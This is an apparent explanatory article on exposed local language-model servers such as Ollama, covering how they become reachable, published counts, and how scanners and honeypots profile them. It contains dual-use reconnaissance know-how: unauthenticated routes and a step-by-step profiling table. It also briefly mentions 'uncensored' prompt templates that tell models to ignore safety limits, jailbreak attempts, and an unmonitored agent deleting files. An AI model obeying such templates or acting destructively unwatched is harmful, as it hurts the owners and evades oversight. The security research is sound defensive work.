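# Security Testing of Local Language-Model Endpoints and the Risks of Unmonitored Model Serving

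## What a local model endpoint is and how it becomes reachable

A local model endpoint is a network address where software on someone's own machine accepts requests for a language model and returns the model's answers. Such endpoints depend on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The program that loads the parameters and handles the requests is called a model server. Ollama, vLLM and llama.cpp are widely used examples, and LM Studio provides the same function in a desktop application. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) attributes the growth of self-hosting to people wanting lower operating costs and more privacy and control.

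These servers usually require no login, which matters once strangers can reach the endpoint. Usually nobody reads what passes through them either. If no automated check examines the requests and replies, the serving is also unmonitored by software, and a model working through a long task under this fully unmonitored serving can do damage while working for its rightful owner, even if strangers can't reach the endpoint.

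### One request and its reply

Suppose someone at a laptop asks a small model, llama3.2, to add two and two. The client program puts the question into an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser sends to a website, and sends it to port 11434 at 127.0.0.1. The operating system uses the port number to determine which program should receive the request, and Ollama uses port 11434. 127.0.0.1 is the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. The request contains the model's name and a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies.

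The server loads the model into memory if it is not already there, runs it on the messages and sends back the reply, either piece by piece or all at once. In an example from a University of Virginia course guide, the reply contains the sentence "2+2 equals 4.", the reason the model stopped, and a count of tokens (word fragments), ten in the input and five in the output.

One such request and reply make a turn. Ollama keeps a model in memory for five minutes by default, but it does not keep the conversation, so the client has to resend the earlier messages with each request. Tool calling, in which a model requests an action that other software carries out, works the same way. The client's request lists the available tools, such as a weather lookup, and the model's reply may name a tool and the inputs for it. The client, not the model server, runs the tool and, as Ollama's developer documentation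 explains, passes the result back to the model in the next request. An agent, a program that repeats this loop until a task is finished, may go through thousands of turns. Because each request includes the history so far, unless the client trims it, anyone who can read a single request from late in the task can see most of what came before.

### Why one client works with many servers

These requests mostly follow OpenAI's layout. An OpenAI-compatible API copies the request format of OpenAI's own service, so that a client written for one server works with others. According to Modular, a company that makes software for running models, many servers copy Chat Completions, the older of OpenAI's two main formats, because so many existing programs support it. Support for the newer format, Responses, varies by server. ellmer, a package for the R programming language, has a single function for Ollama,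 vLLM and various cloud providers, and llama.cpp and LM Studio also offer OpenAI-compatible APIs. To switch from OpenAI's paid service to a local model, a programmer changes only the address, the key and the model's name.

A program may send a key to a local server that does not check it, so the presence of a key is not evidence of protection. OpenAI's client library will not start without an API key, the secret string that identifies a paying customer, so Ollama's examples supply the word "ollama" with the comment "required but ignored". Any other string would work. Ollama's copy of Anthropic's request format, which lets people run the coding agent Claude Code with a local model, also accepts any string as the key.

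### What a caller can do without a login

Besides the copied formats, Ollama has its own routes, which are the parts of the address that select a function. The table below groups these routes by purpose, following Elzer and colleagues, who built a decoy Ollama server to study attackers. It also includes the compatible routes, which are not in their grouping.

| Function | Routes | What a caller without a login can do |
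|---|---|---|
| Version | `/api/version` | Read which release of Ollama is running |
| Model list | `/api/tags`, `/api/ps`, `/v1/models` | See which models the server has and which are in memory |
| Model details | `/api/show` | Read a model's details and its prompt template |
| Model management | `/api/pull`, `/api/push`, `/api/create`, `/api/copy`, `/api/delete` | Make the server download a model, define a new one, copy one under another name, or delete one; publishing to Ollama's registry also requires a signed-in server |
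| Text generation | `/api/generate`, `/api/chat`, `/v1/chat/completions`, `/v1/completions`, `/v1/responses`, `/v1/messages` | Run the installed models on the owner's hardware |
| Embeddings | `/api/embed`, `/v1/embeddings` | Turn text into lists of numbers for use in search |

The local API has no separate administrator role, so anyone who can query a model can also delete it. The copy function is less harmful, but it makes model names unreliable. Ollama's own instructions suggest copying llama3.2 to the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" for programs that expect OpenAI's model. Callers can also tie up the machine without breaking anything. A request can keep a model in memory indefinitely, and according to Ollama's FAQ this overrides the owner's setting. By default, the server queues up to 512 requests before rejecting new ones. The embeddings routes expose less than they may seem to, because they return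 only a numerical version of text the caller supplied. If a search system uses the owner's documents, they are stored in a separate database.

According to Ollama's authentication page in late November 2026, the local API still required no authentication. The API keys described on that page are for direct calls to the company's cloud service, and creating one does not protect a local server.

### How a local server becomes public

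By default, Ollama accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1. Its FAQ states this, and so does *Silent Brothers*, a study of exposed Ollama servers by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys. Reports about exposed servers often wrongly describe Ollama as open to the network from the moment of installation. An outsider can connect only after someone has exposed the server, though that person may not know they have done so.

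The best-known cause of exposure is the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting, which determines the address at which the server accepts connections. Setting it to 0.0.0.0 makes the server accept connections at every network address the machine has. On a laptop behind a home router, this typically lets in the other devices in the house. On a rented server with a public address, it can let in everyone unless a firewall blocks them. Ollama's FAQ offers this change only to readers who want to expose Ollama on their network. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) therefore overstates the case when it calls the setting the "recommended deployment posture" because Ollama documents it as the setup for several users. The description is partly fair, though, because many AI servers are designed for a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one, and the FAQ's general instructions for setting environment variables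 on macOS and Linux use `OLLAMA_HOST` with the value 0.0.0.0 as their example.

Some third-party guides also use this setting. Drupal's *How to set up a provider*, a guide for a website-building system, has readers open port 11434 in the firewall and then start Ollama on 0.0.0.0. The guide's check then shows the server listening on `:::11434`, which means port 11434 on every IPv6 address. IPv6 is the newer internet addressing scheme, so an owner who tests only the older kind of address could miss that the server is exposed. The setting can also be necessary. Google Cloud's *Run LLM inference on GPUs with Gemma 4 and Ollama* uses it for a server in a container on Google's platform, because the server must accept connections from outside the container to be useful. A separate platform setting determines who may call it.

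Running a model server in a container can also expose it to other machines. Docker runs a program in a container, an isolated environment with its own private network. To make the program reachable, the user "publishes" a port, which links a port on the host machine to one in the container. If the user doesn't specify a host address, Docker publishes the port on all of the host's addresses. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls this "insecure by default" and warns that the port becomes available to the outside world. The start command in Ollama's Docker instructions publishes port 11434 without specifying a host address, so anyone who runs it as written opens the port on every address of the host. Checking that host for a changed `OLLAMA_HOST` would not reveal the exposure.

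A firewall on the same machine may not block access to the model. Ubuntu and Debian ship with a simple firewall tool, ufw, but Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* describes Docker and ufw as incompatible because Docker redirects traffic for published ports during network address translation, before ufw's rules apply. An owner can therefore block port 11434 in ufw, see the block listed, and still have a reachable model. This does not affect a firewall outside the machine, at the router or the hosting company.

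Tunnels and proxies expose a server that listens only on the loopback address. A tunnel is a small program on the owner's machine that opens an outgoing connection to a company such as ngrok or Cloudflare. The company provides a public web address and forwards whatever arrives there through the connection. Because the connection starts from inside, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic does not stop it. A reverse proxy such as Nginx accepts requests on a public port and forwards them to Ollama without an outside company.

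Ollama's FAQ gives short examples for both, none of which includes a login. The Nginx example forwards every route, including deletion, and accepts unencrypted connections on port 80. All of the examples also rewrite the header that names the server the client meant to reach, so a remote request arrives labelled "localhost:11434". Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, a German guide for owners of open servers, points out that readers have to add the login themselves. This step is easy to skip because the setup works without a login.

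SentinelLABS attributes exposure to "a single configuration change", meaning a change to the listening address. This fairly describes how little effort exposure takes, but it is too narrow as an account of the causes. A tunnel or proxy can expose a server without that change, and a published Docker port leaves no trace of one in the host's settings. SentinelLABS did not sort the servers it found by cause, and a server listening on 0.0.0.0 looks much the same from outside as a published container port, so how common each cause is remains unknown.

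### When the local server is not local

Since September 2025, an Ollama server has also been able to pass requests to models that run elsewhere. Ollama's *Cloud models* (2025) introduced entries such as `qwen3-coder:480b-cloud`, a model far too large for an ordinary computer. The user downloads the entry like any other model and can use the usual commands on it, but as datawookie.dev's *Ollama Cloud* (2026) explains, the model itself runs remotely. The model list shows a dash instead of a size for the entry. Programs call it through the same local address and in the same formats, and the local server forwards the request to Ollama's data centre and relays the reply.

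Running these models requires an Ollama account. The owner signs in once from the server, and Ollama's software then attaches the owner's credentials to every cloud request, including those that arrive through the local API. The cloud service checks the account, but the local server does not check who sent the request, so strangers who can reach it can use the account without seeing a password or key. Cornelißen observes that this requires no software flaw.

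How this affects the owner depends on their plan. Ollama's *Pricing* lists a free tier with some cloud use, a $20 monthly plan with fifty times as much and three cloud models at once, and a $100 plan with five times more than that. A stranger's requests would presumably use up some of the owner's allowance and compete for the limited number of models that can run at once. However, a `:cloud` entry is weak evidence that a given server allows this. Cornelißen, writing about a scan by the security company Rapid7 that found such entries on most open Ollama servers, stresses that an entry in the list does not prove that anyone has signed in.

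Choosing a cloud model over a local one also affects privacy. Ollama does not see prompts sent to a local model. Ollama's *Cloud* states that the company processes prompts and responses for cloud models to answer requests, but does not train on them. An owner who chose self-hosting to keep documents on site can lose that benefit by selecting a cloud model from the same list. Ollama provides a switch that turns the cloud features off.

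### Who can reach the model, and who sees what it does

Exposure determines who can reach the model. An owner can learn little from this about who sees what the model does, and vice versa.

A local model endpoint can be closed to outsiders and still go unmonitored. If a developer leaves Ollama on the loopback address and sets Claude Code to work on it overnight, no outsider can reach the model. But if no person or program checks the turns, the agent may delete the wrong files, and the developer will find out only when the files are missing. By contrast, the decoy that Elzer and colleagues built was both public and monitored. They left it on the open internet for 84 days, without a login, and recorded the requests it received. It had no real model behind it, but an owner could log a real public server in the same way.

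Commercial platforms generally combine access control with some monitoring for abuse, which SentinelLABS found missing from self-hosted servers. Using a `:cloud` model does not provide that monitoring for the owner, because Ollama promises in its FAQ not to store or log the content of cloud requests. This is good for privacy, but it means the owner cannot get a transcript from Ollama afterwards. Moving an exposed server back to the loopback address would not help the developer with the overnight agent, and logging every request does not stop a stranger from sending them.

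## How many endpoints are open to the internet

Published figures for exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to about 300,000, mostly because researchers used different methods. Some counted every host they saw over most of a year, while others counted only those they could reach at one time, and they define "exposed" differently. Counts of servers reachable at one time mostly fall between about 8,000 and 25,000. Most of this work concerns Ollama, so the number for other model servers is less certain.

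### Running totals and one-day counts

SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 distinct Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. This total is cumulative and includes hosts that appeared only once. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu et al., 2026) also gives a cumulative total, which Elzer and colleagues cite as 152,137 endpoints over 362 days.

A running total across repeated scans can far exceed the number of machines, because scanners usually identify a host by its address and many internet providers periodically change their home customers' addresses. Suppose 100 people run exposed servers at home, each with an address that changes weekly, and another 100 rent servers with fixed addresses. A researcher who scans once a week for ten weeks finds 200 servers each time, but the running total reaches 1,100 because the home servers have used 1,000 addresses and the rented servers 100. Home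 addresses make up half of each scan but 91% of the running total.

The fixed addresses in this example are 9% of the total but account for half of all sightings. SentinelLABS found a similar imbalance. About 23,000 of its hosts (13%) accounted for nearly 76% of observations, while 36% of hosts appeared exactly once. Changing addresses could produce much of this pattern, but so could people trying Ollama on a rented machine for an afternoon. The published figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

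The SentinelLABS data also allow a rough estimate of the number of hosts seen per day. The project recorded 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. Each host contributes at least one observation on any day it is seen, so the average number of hosts per day cannot have been higher than that. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts in a one-day count in September 2025, so the two projects' results are compatible even though their headline numbers differ eightfold.

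Later counts are lower. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), by LeakIX, a company that scans for exposed services, counted 12,269 servers without a login in February 2026. According to Cornelißen, Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers on 10 November 2026, and more than half showed signs that strangers had already accessed them.

### Stale entries, decoys and coverage

Researchers often query a search engine such as Shodan or FOFA instead of scanning the internet themselves. These services store devices' responses to earlier scans. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used FOFA to find 320,102 services from 15 software projects as of April 2025. Ollama accounted for 155,423 of them, vLLM for 6,077 and llama.cpp for 4,234.

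The larger total includes software other than model servers, such as 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, a chat interface that runs in a browser, and 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which people use for all kinds of programming. It also counts some machines more than once, since 6,206 of the entries belonged to a single web domain, nellasushi.es, and led to just two addresses.

Stored entries also go out of date. estudely's blog post *How I hacked (ahem) found out about more than 10,000 Ollama servers* checked roughly 10,000 Shodan results and found only 3,762 active Ollama servers.

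Some of the hits are decoys, also called honeypots. More than half of the 21,100 hosts Censys found were in one Amazon network. Over 70% of the hosts there offered 49 or more different services, whereas no host at the German provider Hetzner offered more than 26. Ordinary machines rarely run so many services, so Censys dropped every host with more than 45, which left about 10,600. This rough cut-off would miss a decoy that imitates only Ollama, as Elzer and colleagues' did. SentinelLABS describes no such filter, so its total probably includes decoys.

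Scans that check only Ollama's default port, 11434, undercount exposed instances. Censys scans all 65,535 ports and found over a quarter of Ollama instances on other ports.

The security company Cyera gives the highest estimate, about 300,000 exposed servers, which Borecraft repeats in a bulletin about a flaw in Ollama. This is about 70% above SentinelLABS's running total and 28 times Censys's filtered count. None of the scans supports a number that high for servers exposed at the same time.

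### Reachable, listing models or answering prompts

A server can be reachable from the internet and still require a login. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* reports that the security company Intruder found more than 12,000 copies of Open WebUI online, only 24 of which did not require a login. Even for Ollama, which has no login of its own, a count depends on how thoroughly the researcher checks each server.

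Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, count a model server as exposed only if it passes three successive checks: its port accepts a connection, it sends a reply typical of a particular program, and it returns information about its models when asked. Among 281.9 million home routers and similar devices with IPv6 addresses, they confirmed one Ollama server. People seldom run models on a router, so this result is weak evidence about the computers behind those devices.

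Hou and colleagues' results changed greatly when they checked more carefully. In their 2025 preprint, 75% of 384 sampled Ollama addresses returned a model list and 57% generated text. For the published version, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, probed all 155,423 addresses:

- 14.69% gave any response
- 4.50%, or 7,001 addresses, listed their models
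- 0.19%, or about 300, generated text

The published paper excludes many replies that turned out to be generic boilerplate rather than real output from Ollama. Both versions report 309 responding addresses, but the sample was 384 in the preprint and 877 in the published paper. The 75% figure should no longer be used.

The new figure for text generation probably underestimates how many servers a stranger could use. A text request has to name a model that the server has, so a probe that doesn't first read the model list can fail on an open server. Access control also makes it hard to explain why about 14.5% of addresses revealed their version but only 4.5% listed their models, since Ollama requires a login for neither. The gap might come from proxies that forward only some routes, from decoys, or from how the researchers classified replies.

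Censys avoided the naming problem by trying every model on each server's list. It asked the 10,600 servers about their purpose and their prompt, and about 1,500, or about 14%, answered at least one question. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* reports that 214 of 1,139 servers responded with a working model, a similar rate of 18.8%. Intruder found a higher rate, about 31%, when it sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers and 1,652 replied.

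Cisco's and Intruder's samples are too different for the gap between their results to be evidence of an upward trend, though Marr treats it as such. Cisco used Shodan, while Intruder searched public records of security certificates for host names such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". Someone who has given a server a name and a certificate is more likely to keep a working model on it.

A server that doesn't answer a scanner may still be open. It may be slow to load a model. Elzer and colleagues' decoy waits 52 to 54 seconds to imitate a server switching models, and a scanner may give up sooner. The server may also have no model yet. Cisco found none loaded on about 80% of the servers in its study, but a stranger could still have installed one. An answer also doesn't prove that the server runs a real model, because one version of the decoy can do simple sums, which would be enough to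 pass Cisco's arithmetic test.

### The claim of 22-fold growth

insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, compares Cisco's 1,139 servers in September 2025 with more than 25,000 in April 2026, a 22-fold increase. Both numbers come from Shodan. insecurestack accepts that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but argues that better indexing alone cannot explain such a large difference.

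Cisco's starting figure was too low. In the same month, Censys found 21,100 hosts, or 10,600 without the likely decoys, so Cisco had missed most of the servers already online. Cisco also describes a narrower query than the one insecurestack ran, although insecurestack says it repeated Cisco's. Cisco looked for the word "Ollama" in responses from port 11434, whereas insecurestack searched for everything Shodan had labelled as Ollama, on any port. Cisco found over 1,000 of its servers in the first ten minutes, so its tool may have stopped retrieving results early, although Cisco doesn't list this among its limitations.

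| Date | Source | Basis of the count | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cisco | Shodan, port 11434 only | 1,139 |
| September 2025 | Censys | Own scan, all ports | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| February 2026 | LeakIX | Own scan, servers without a login | 12,269 |
| April 2026 | insecurestack | Shodan's Ollama label | More than 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Elzer and colleagues | Shodan's Ollama label | Nearly 20,000 |
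| November 2026 | Rapid7, as reported by Cornelißen | Own scan, open servers | 7,675 |

The increase to April 2026 is less than a fifth if the starting point is Censys' unfiltered count instead of Cisco's, and even that may only reflect the change of scanner. The two most comparable counts in the table come from searches for Shodan's Ollama label, where the number fell by about a fifth between April and September 2026. The stricter counts by Censys, LeakIX and Rapid7 rose slightly and then fell. Coverage differs too much between counts to tell whether exposure is really declining, but the evidence is clearly against a 22-fold rise.

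### Who runs the servers

SentinelLABS classified 56% of the hosts it counted as being on telecom networks of the kind that supply home internet connections. When it grouped the same hosts differently, 32% were on telecom or residential networks and 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% fitted no category. These are shares of a running total, so they may exaggerate the share of home machines, which can be counted again when their addresses change.

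Censys' one-day count is more concentrated in rented servers, at companies such as Hetzner, Contabo and OVH, but has a long tail across 1,229 networks. SentinelLABS found that servers rented from smaller hosting companies stayed online longer and were more often running a model. Machines on home and telecom networks had more models installed but ran them less of the time.

The ranking of countries also depends on which count is used. Nearly a third of the hosts SentinelLABS found were in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*, compared with 22.5% of those Cisco found, about 15% of Rapid7's and 14% of LeakIX's. Rapid7 found more hosts in Germany (1,306) than in any other country. insecurestack attributes the high German numbers to hosting companies that promote self-hosted models with tutorials and one-click templates but say too little about security.

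It is much harder to tell who owns a server. Cisco found a few custom models whose names identified the organisation, and some replies to Intruder's "Hello" suggested a purpose, such as health advice or managing a company's cloud systems, but usually there is no such clue. As insecurestack points out, a student's project and a service handling customer data for a regulated company can look identical from outside, so the surveys cannot show how many of these servers belong to businesses.

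### What the servers run

Most exposed servers run fairly small models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common families in SentinelLABS's data, whether ranked by hosts or observations. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26% of hosts. In Censys' count, about 87% of the running models took up 10 gigabytes or less, small enough for many home graphics cards. These servers sometimes also give access to larger models. Intruder found 518 entries that passed requests on to well-known commercial models, which a stranger could use at someone else's expense.

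A server can have a model installed without anyone using it. When insecurestack checked a sample of 254 servers in the EU at different times of day, between 8% and 12% had a model loaded in memory.

SentinelLABS reports that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling. On 38%, the advertised abilities were text generation and tool calling, and SentinelLABS describes these systems as "wired to interface with external software". That description goes further than the evidence, because tools run in the client and a scan of the model server doesn't reveal which clients the owner has connected. A stranger who finds such a server can use its model to drive their own tools, but doesn't automatically gain access to the owner's files. The danger is greater where the exposed address belongs to an application that runs tools itself, but neither percentage measures how often this happens.

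At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, used standard "uncensored" prompt templates, which tell a model to ignore its safety limits. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because its researchers could see only the prompts that servers disclosed. The figure also excludes models modified not to refuse requests, since these need no special prompt.

### Shared models and formats as a common weakness

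SentinelLABS argues that exposed servers are so alike that a single flaw could affect a large share of them at once. It points to the three dominant model families and to quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters with less precision. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of hosts. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw discovered in how models in this format process certain text would affect owners everywhere.

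The argument is stronger for shared models than for the shared format. Anyone can download the same Llama model that thousands of servers use, privately find prompts that make it misbehave, and then try those prompts on all those servers. But two different models stored as Q4_K_M may respond differently to the same prompt. They do share the code that reads the format, so a bug in that code could affect both. SentinelLABS gives no example of a flaw that works across models because of their quantization.

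Cisco found OpenAI-compatible API routes on 88.89% of the endpoints it studied and concluded that attackers could reuse one tool against many kinds of server. The reasoning is sound, since the format is meant to let one client work with different servers. But the percentage adds little support, because Cisco studied only Ollama servers, which have these routes built in. A shared format also makes abuse easier only on servers that accept requests without a login.

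The most direct common weakness is outdated server software. Malware Patrol's *Over 14,000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet* examined a sample of 4,400 servers and found that only about 7% were running the latest stable version of Ollama. The most common version, 0.5.7, was running on 13%. Many exposed servers therefore remain vulnerable after the developers fix a flaw.

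## How endpoints are found, identified and profiled

Profiling an endpoint means working out its software, version, models and abilities from its responses. It doesn't require a break-in, because a model server gives most of this information to any client that requests it. In a log, profiling looks like a series of short, harmless requests. They often come in the order below, though many visitors stop after one or two steps and some go straight to a prompt.

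| Step | Typical request to an Ollama server | What the visitor learns | What denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A connection to port 11434, or a lookup in Shodan or Censys | Something answers at this address | Listening only on the loopback address, or a firewall outside the machine |
| Recognising the software | `/` | The program is Ollama | A proxy that demands a login on every route, including the root page |
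| Version and models | `/api/version`, `/api/tags`, `/v1/models`, `/api/ps` | The release, the installed models and which are in memory | The same login, or a proxy that doesn't forward these routes |
| Advertised abilities | `/api/show` | Whether a model supports tool calling or images, and its prompt template | As above |
| Trivial prompt | "hi" | Whether a model really answers, and how fast | A login on every text generation route |
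| Identity test | A sum, a riddle or a question about the model's name | Which model it is, or whether there is one at all | Only the login, since any caller who can send prompts can test the model |

Listening only on the loopback address prevents every step, provided no tunnel, proxy or published container port leads to the server.

### From an open port to a working model

A server's owner may never see it being discovered, because someone who finds it through Shodan reads a stored copy of an earlier reply and leaves nothing in the server's log. Elzer and colleagues suspect that many visitors found their decoys this way. Only 1,072 of the 2,793 addresses that contacted the decoys requested the root page, where a program that didn't yet know what software the server ran might be expected to start.

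Search engines take anywhere from hours to days to list a new server. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment from spring 2026 in which Shodan found a decoy within three hours. *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the security blog CyberDesserts, describes a 72-hour test with 13 imitation services. Shodan listed only one of them, after about two days, while Censys listed six. An owner who looks up their address in Shodan and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the server is hidden.

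Moving the server to another port gives little protection. In the CyberDesserts test, one group of seven addresses tried a list of 491 paths on every open port it found. Across all visitors, 79.6% of requests for AI-specific paths went to ports other than the usual ones, although 79.8% of real Ollama hosts in Shodan's data from the same month were on the usual port, 11434.

Many visitors connect or request the root page without asking for the model list. *An analysis of how internet scanners are targeting AI infrastructure* reports 30 days of traffic to port 11434 on one network of sensors. The sensors recorded 549 bare connections from 95 addresses, 248 requests for the root page from 120 addresses, and 129 requests for the model list from 31 addresses.

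A visitor can use the version number to infer which known flaws the server probably still has, and the model list to judge whether the server is worth using. Blocking only Ollama's own list at `/api/tags` leaves the same names readable at `/v1/models`, a route that 203 addresses tried on Elzer and colleagues' decoys. Hiding both lists slows a persistent visitor, who can still guess model names and see which ones work. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes a campaign in which two addresses tried at least 73 model endpoints, covering every major model family.

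Fewer visitors ask about a model's abilities through `/api/show` than list the available models through `/api/tags`. Elzer and colleagues counted 128 addresses on the first route and 979 on the second. Blocking `/api/show` hides the description but leaves the abilities in place, so a caller can still test for tool use by attaching a tool to a chat request and seeing whether the model tries to use it. Some visitors in the study attached tools for checking the weather or reading a file.

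Scanners then send a trivial prompt to check whether a listed model works. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports that its decoys received about 60,000 simple prompts and version checks from 235 addresses between February and June 2026. The decoys imitated Ollama, two programs for building AI applications and agents, and LiteLLM, a gateway (a server placed in front of one or more models). One address sent "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times. Another sent "hello" about 23,000 times across 31 models. If the 60,000 includes these prompts, as their simplicity suggests, the two addresses sent nearly three quarters of the total. The second address also tried 40 different keys, including a default key for LiteLLM, so requiring a key gives little protection if the owner never changes the default.

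### What the decoys recorded

Most of what is known about profiling comes from honeypots, because owners of real servers seldom keep logs and rarely publish them. Elzer and colleagues ran four copies of their honeypot, Ollure, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two at a cloud company in Frankfurt and two on their university's network. At each site, one copy gave fixed replies, while the other stored each visitor's actions from the past half hour, so that a model the visitor had "downloaded" then appeared in the list of models.

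The four copies received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, and 79% of the requests were for information about the service or its models. Another 3,983 were attempts to change the models. Nearly all of these were downloads from only 45 addresses, and 94% of the downloads went to one of the four copies. Visitors sent about 56,000 requests to run a model, and only 19 of these were harmful prompts, such as a request for drug-making instructions.

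Hammouchi and Lenzini built a broader decoy, InferD, which imitates 14 services on one server, including model servers, databases and commercial model APIs. It answers every request with stored replies. Over eight weeks from May to July 2026, it received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, 71% of which sent only one request. Requests for model lists and root pages made up 64% of the total. Hammouchi and Lenzini present the deployment as a test of InferD, and say that one server over a short period can't support claims about the internet as a whole. Their most striking capture, a credential-stealing program, came from only three addresses.

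The largest count comes from Vectoral, a company that sells abuse detection to AI providers. Lenhard reports in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (2026) that the company's 14 decoys imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM for four weeks from late October 2026. They received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, and the first malicious request arrived within five hours. About three quarters of the requests were for model lists, versions and health checks. Vectoral has a commercial interest in the threat looking serious, but the account is fairly restrained, with jailbreak attempts, which try to talk a model out of its safety limits, coming from only about 33 addresses.

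GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning, logged 91,403 sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 88% of them in eleven days.

Kaspersky describes an experiment in which an unnamed investigator disguised a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, as a powerful AI server, using 500 saved replies from a real Qwen3 model. The device handled more than 113,000 requests in a month, 23% of them aimed at AI services.

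HIVE-AI, a decoy by Yáñez and Tobón (2026), imitated five model APIs at a single site. Elzer and colleagues report that it collected 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days, and that its main purpose was to test a system for analysing attacks safely.

Dividing each total by the number of decoys and days makes the studies easier to compare:

| Study | Decoys and duration | Requests | Addresses | Requests per decoy per day |
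|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollure (Elzer and colleagues) | 4 for 84 days | 290,887 | 2,793 | About 870 |
| InferD (Hammouchi and Lenzini) | 1 for 8 weeks | 24,192 | 2,342 | About 430 |
| Vectoral (Lenhard) | 14 for 4 weeks | 426,832 | 11,312 | About 1,090 |
| HIVE-AI | 1 for 20 days | 16,682 | 1,229 | About 830 |
| Raspberry Pi (Kaspersky) | 1 for about a month | More than 113,000 | Thousands | About 3,800, of which 870 aimed at AI |

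The rates are closer than the totals, but a single looping program can change any of them. One address sent 63,690 requests to one of Ollure's simpler copies, about 22% of all requests the four copies recorded. The number of addresses is a somewhat better guide to how many people are interested, though one operator can use many. In Ollure's data, 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four copies. Elzer and colleagues suggest that either few actors scan the whole internet for these servers or the large campaigns spread their work over separate pools of addresses.

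### Why the share asking for text differs so much

On Ollure, 1,013 addresses (36%) tried `/api/generate`, Ollama's main route for generating text, while only about 6% of addresses on Vectoral's decoys asked a model to generate anything.

This is partly because the two studies count different visitors. Ollure's counts for each Ollama route add up to exactly its total of 290,887, so the total contains only requests to those routes. A program looking for a WordPress site would be counted only if it also requested one of them. Vectoral's total includes 1,362 addresses that searched for passwords and configuration files, and 1,427 that tried to attack other software.

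This explains less of the gap than one might expect. Of Vectoral's 11,312 addresses, 9,853 made at least one request that Lenhard classes as taking inventory. Even if only those 9,853 count as visitors, the share that requested text stays below 7%.

The mix of software probably matters more. Lenhard's inventory category includes health checks, which a general-purpose scanner may send to any web server it finds. vLLM normally uses port 8000, as do many other web programs, so a decoy there would attract many visitors with no interest in language models. Ollure listened only on port 11434, where most visitors were presumably looking for Ollama. A breakdown by product would test this explanation, but Lenhard doesn't give one. The gap is also smaller when measured in requests, at 19% for Ollure and 7.6% for Vectoral.

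A similar difference may explain why most of InferD's visitors sent only one request, while about two thirds of visits to Ollure involved more than one (counting each address once per copy of Ollure). InferD's 14 services used several ports that general scanners routinely try.

### Telling researchers from attackers

Requests alone reveal little about who sent them. A university measuring exposure and a thief looking for free computing both begin by reading the model list. In one campaign that GreyNoise observed, 62 addresses tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers, which is an attack technique. GreyNoise judged that the senders were probably researchers or bug bounty hunters, because their tools were standard in that work. In the other campaign, two addresses sent only innocuous messages such as "hi" and "How many states are there in the United States?", but GreyNoise attributed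 them to a professional threat actor.

That second judgement rests on the history of the two addresses, both of which GreyNoise had already seen trying to exploit more than 200 known flaws elsewhere. The evidence is reasonable, but it is about who was asking and doesn't show what they meant to do with the answers. In *How many states are there in the United States?* (2026), Stevens, a handler at the SANS Internet Storm Center, reports the same prompt in other honeypot logs and interprets it as a search for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit.

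Zenity Labs concludes that its own visitors were part of a broader malicious campaign, partly because security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. These flags are weaker evidence than GreyNoise's, since a service may flag an address just for scanning. CyberDesserts sorted its visitors into five classes and considered only one, programs searching for passwords and cloud credentials, clearly malicious. It thought the others looked like commercial scanners or research. Its busiest visitor, the group of seven addresses behind 75.7% of the traffic, openly identified itself while scanning.

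The name a scanner gives itself doesn't prove who runs it. CyberDesserts recorded seven addresses whose software used a name resembling Shodan's but that weren't on Shodan's network. It explains this as someone taking targets from Shodan and then scanning them independently. If so, a search engine's harmless scan had given someone else a list of targets.

Decoys are also poor at recording the most capable visitors. Nobody used the credentials that InferD planted as bait, and it recorded no extended sessions of tool use. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that anyone able to run such a session can also test whether the model reasons, and leave when it doesn't. Kaspersky's investigator found that nobody tried to run code on the Raspberry Pi, but Kaspersky calls this surprising and possibly the result of a gap in the logging.

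A decoy server can count download requests, but not how many owners of real servers lost computing time or data to the same visitors.

### Why strangers send sums and riddles

Arithmetic accounted for about 60% of the prompts on Ollure's main generation route. These prompts were probably tests, since a question such as 7 times 8 has one right answer, which a program can check without a person reading the reply.

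Changing the question each time also catches decoys that rely on stored answers. A decoy can store the capital of France, but it can't store a reply for every random string. Ollure received 1,536 requests to reverse a string, and 1,531 of them were different. The Raspberry Pi's stored replies were good enough for a superficial check, but by the experiment's third week one scanning program had added simple abstract questions to tell a live model from canned answers.

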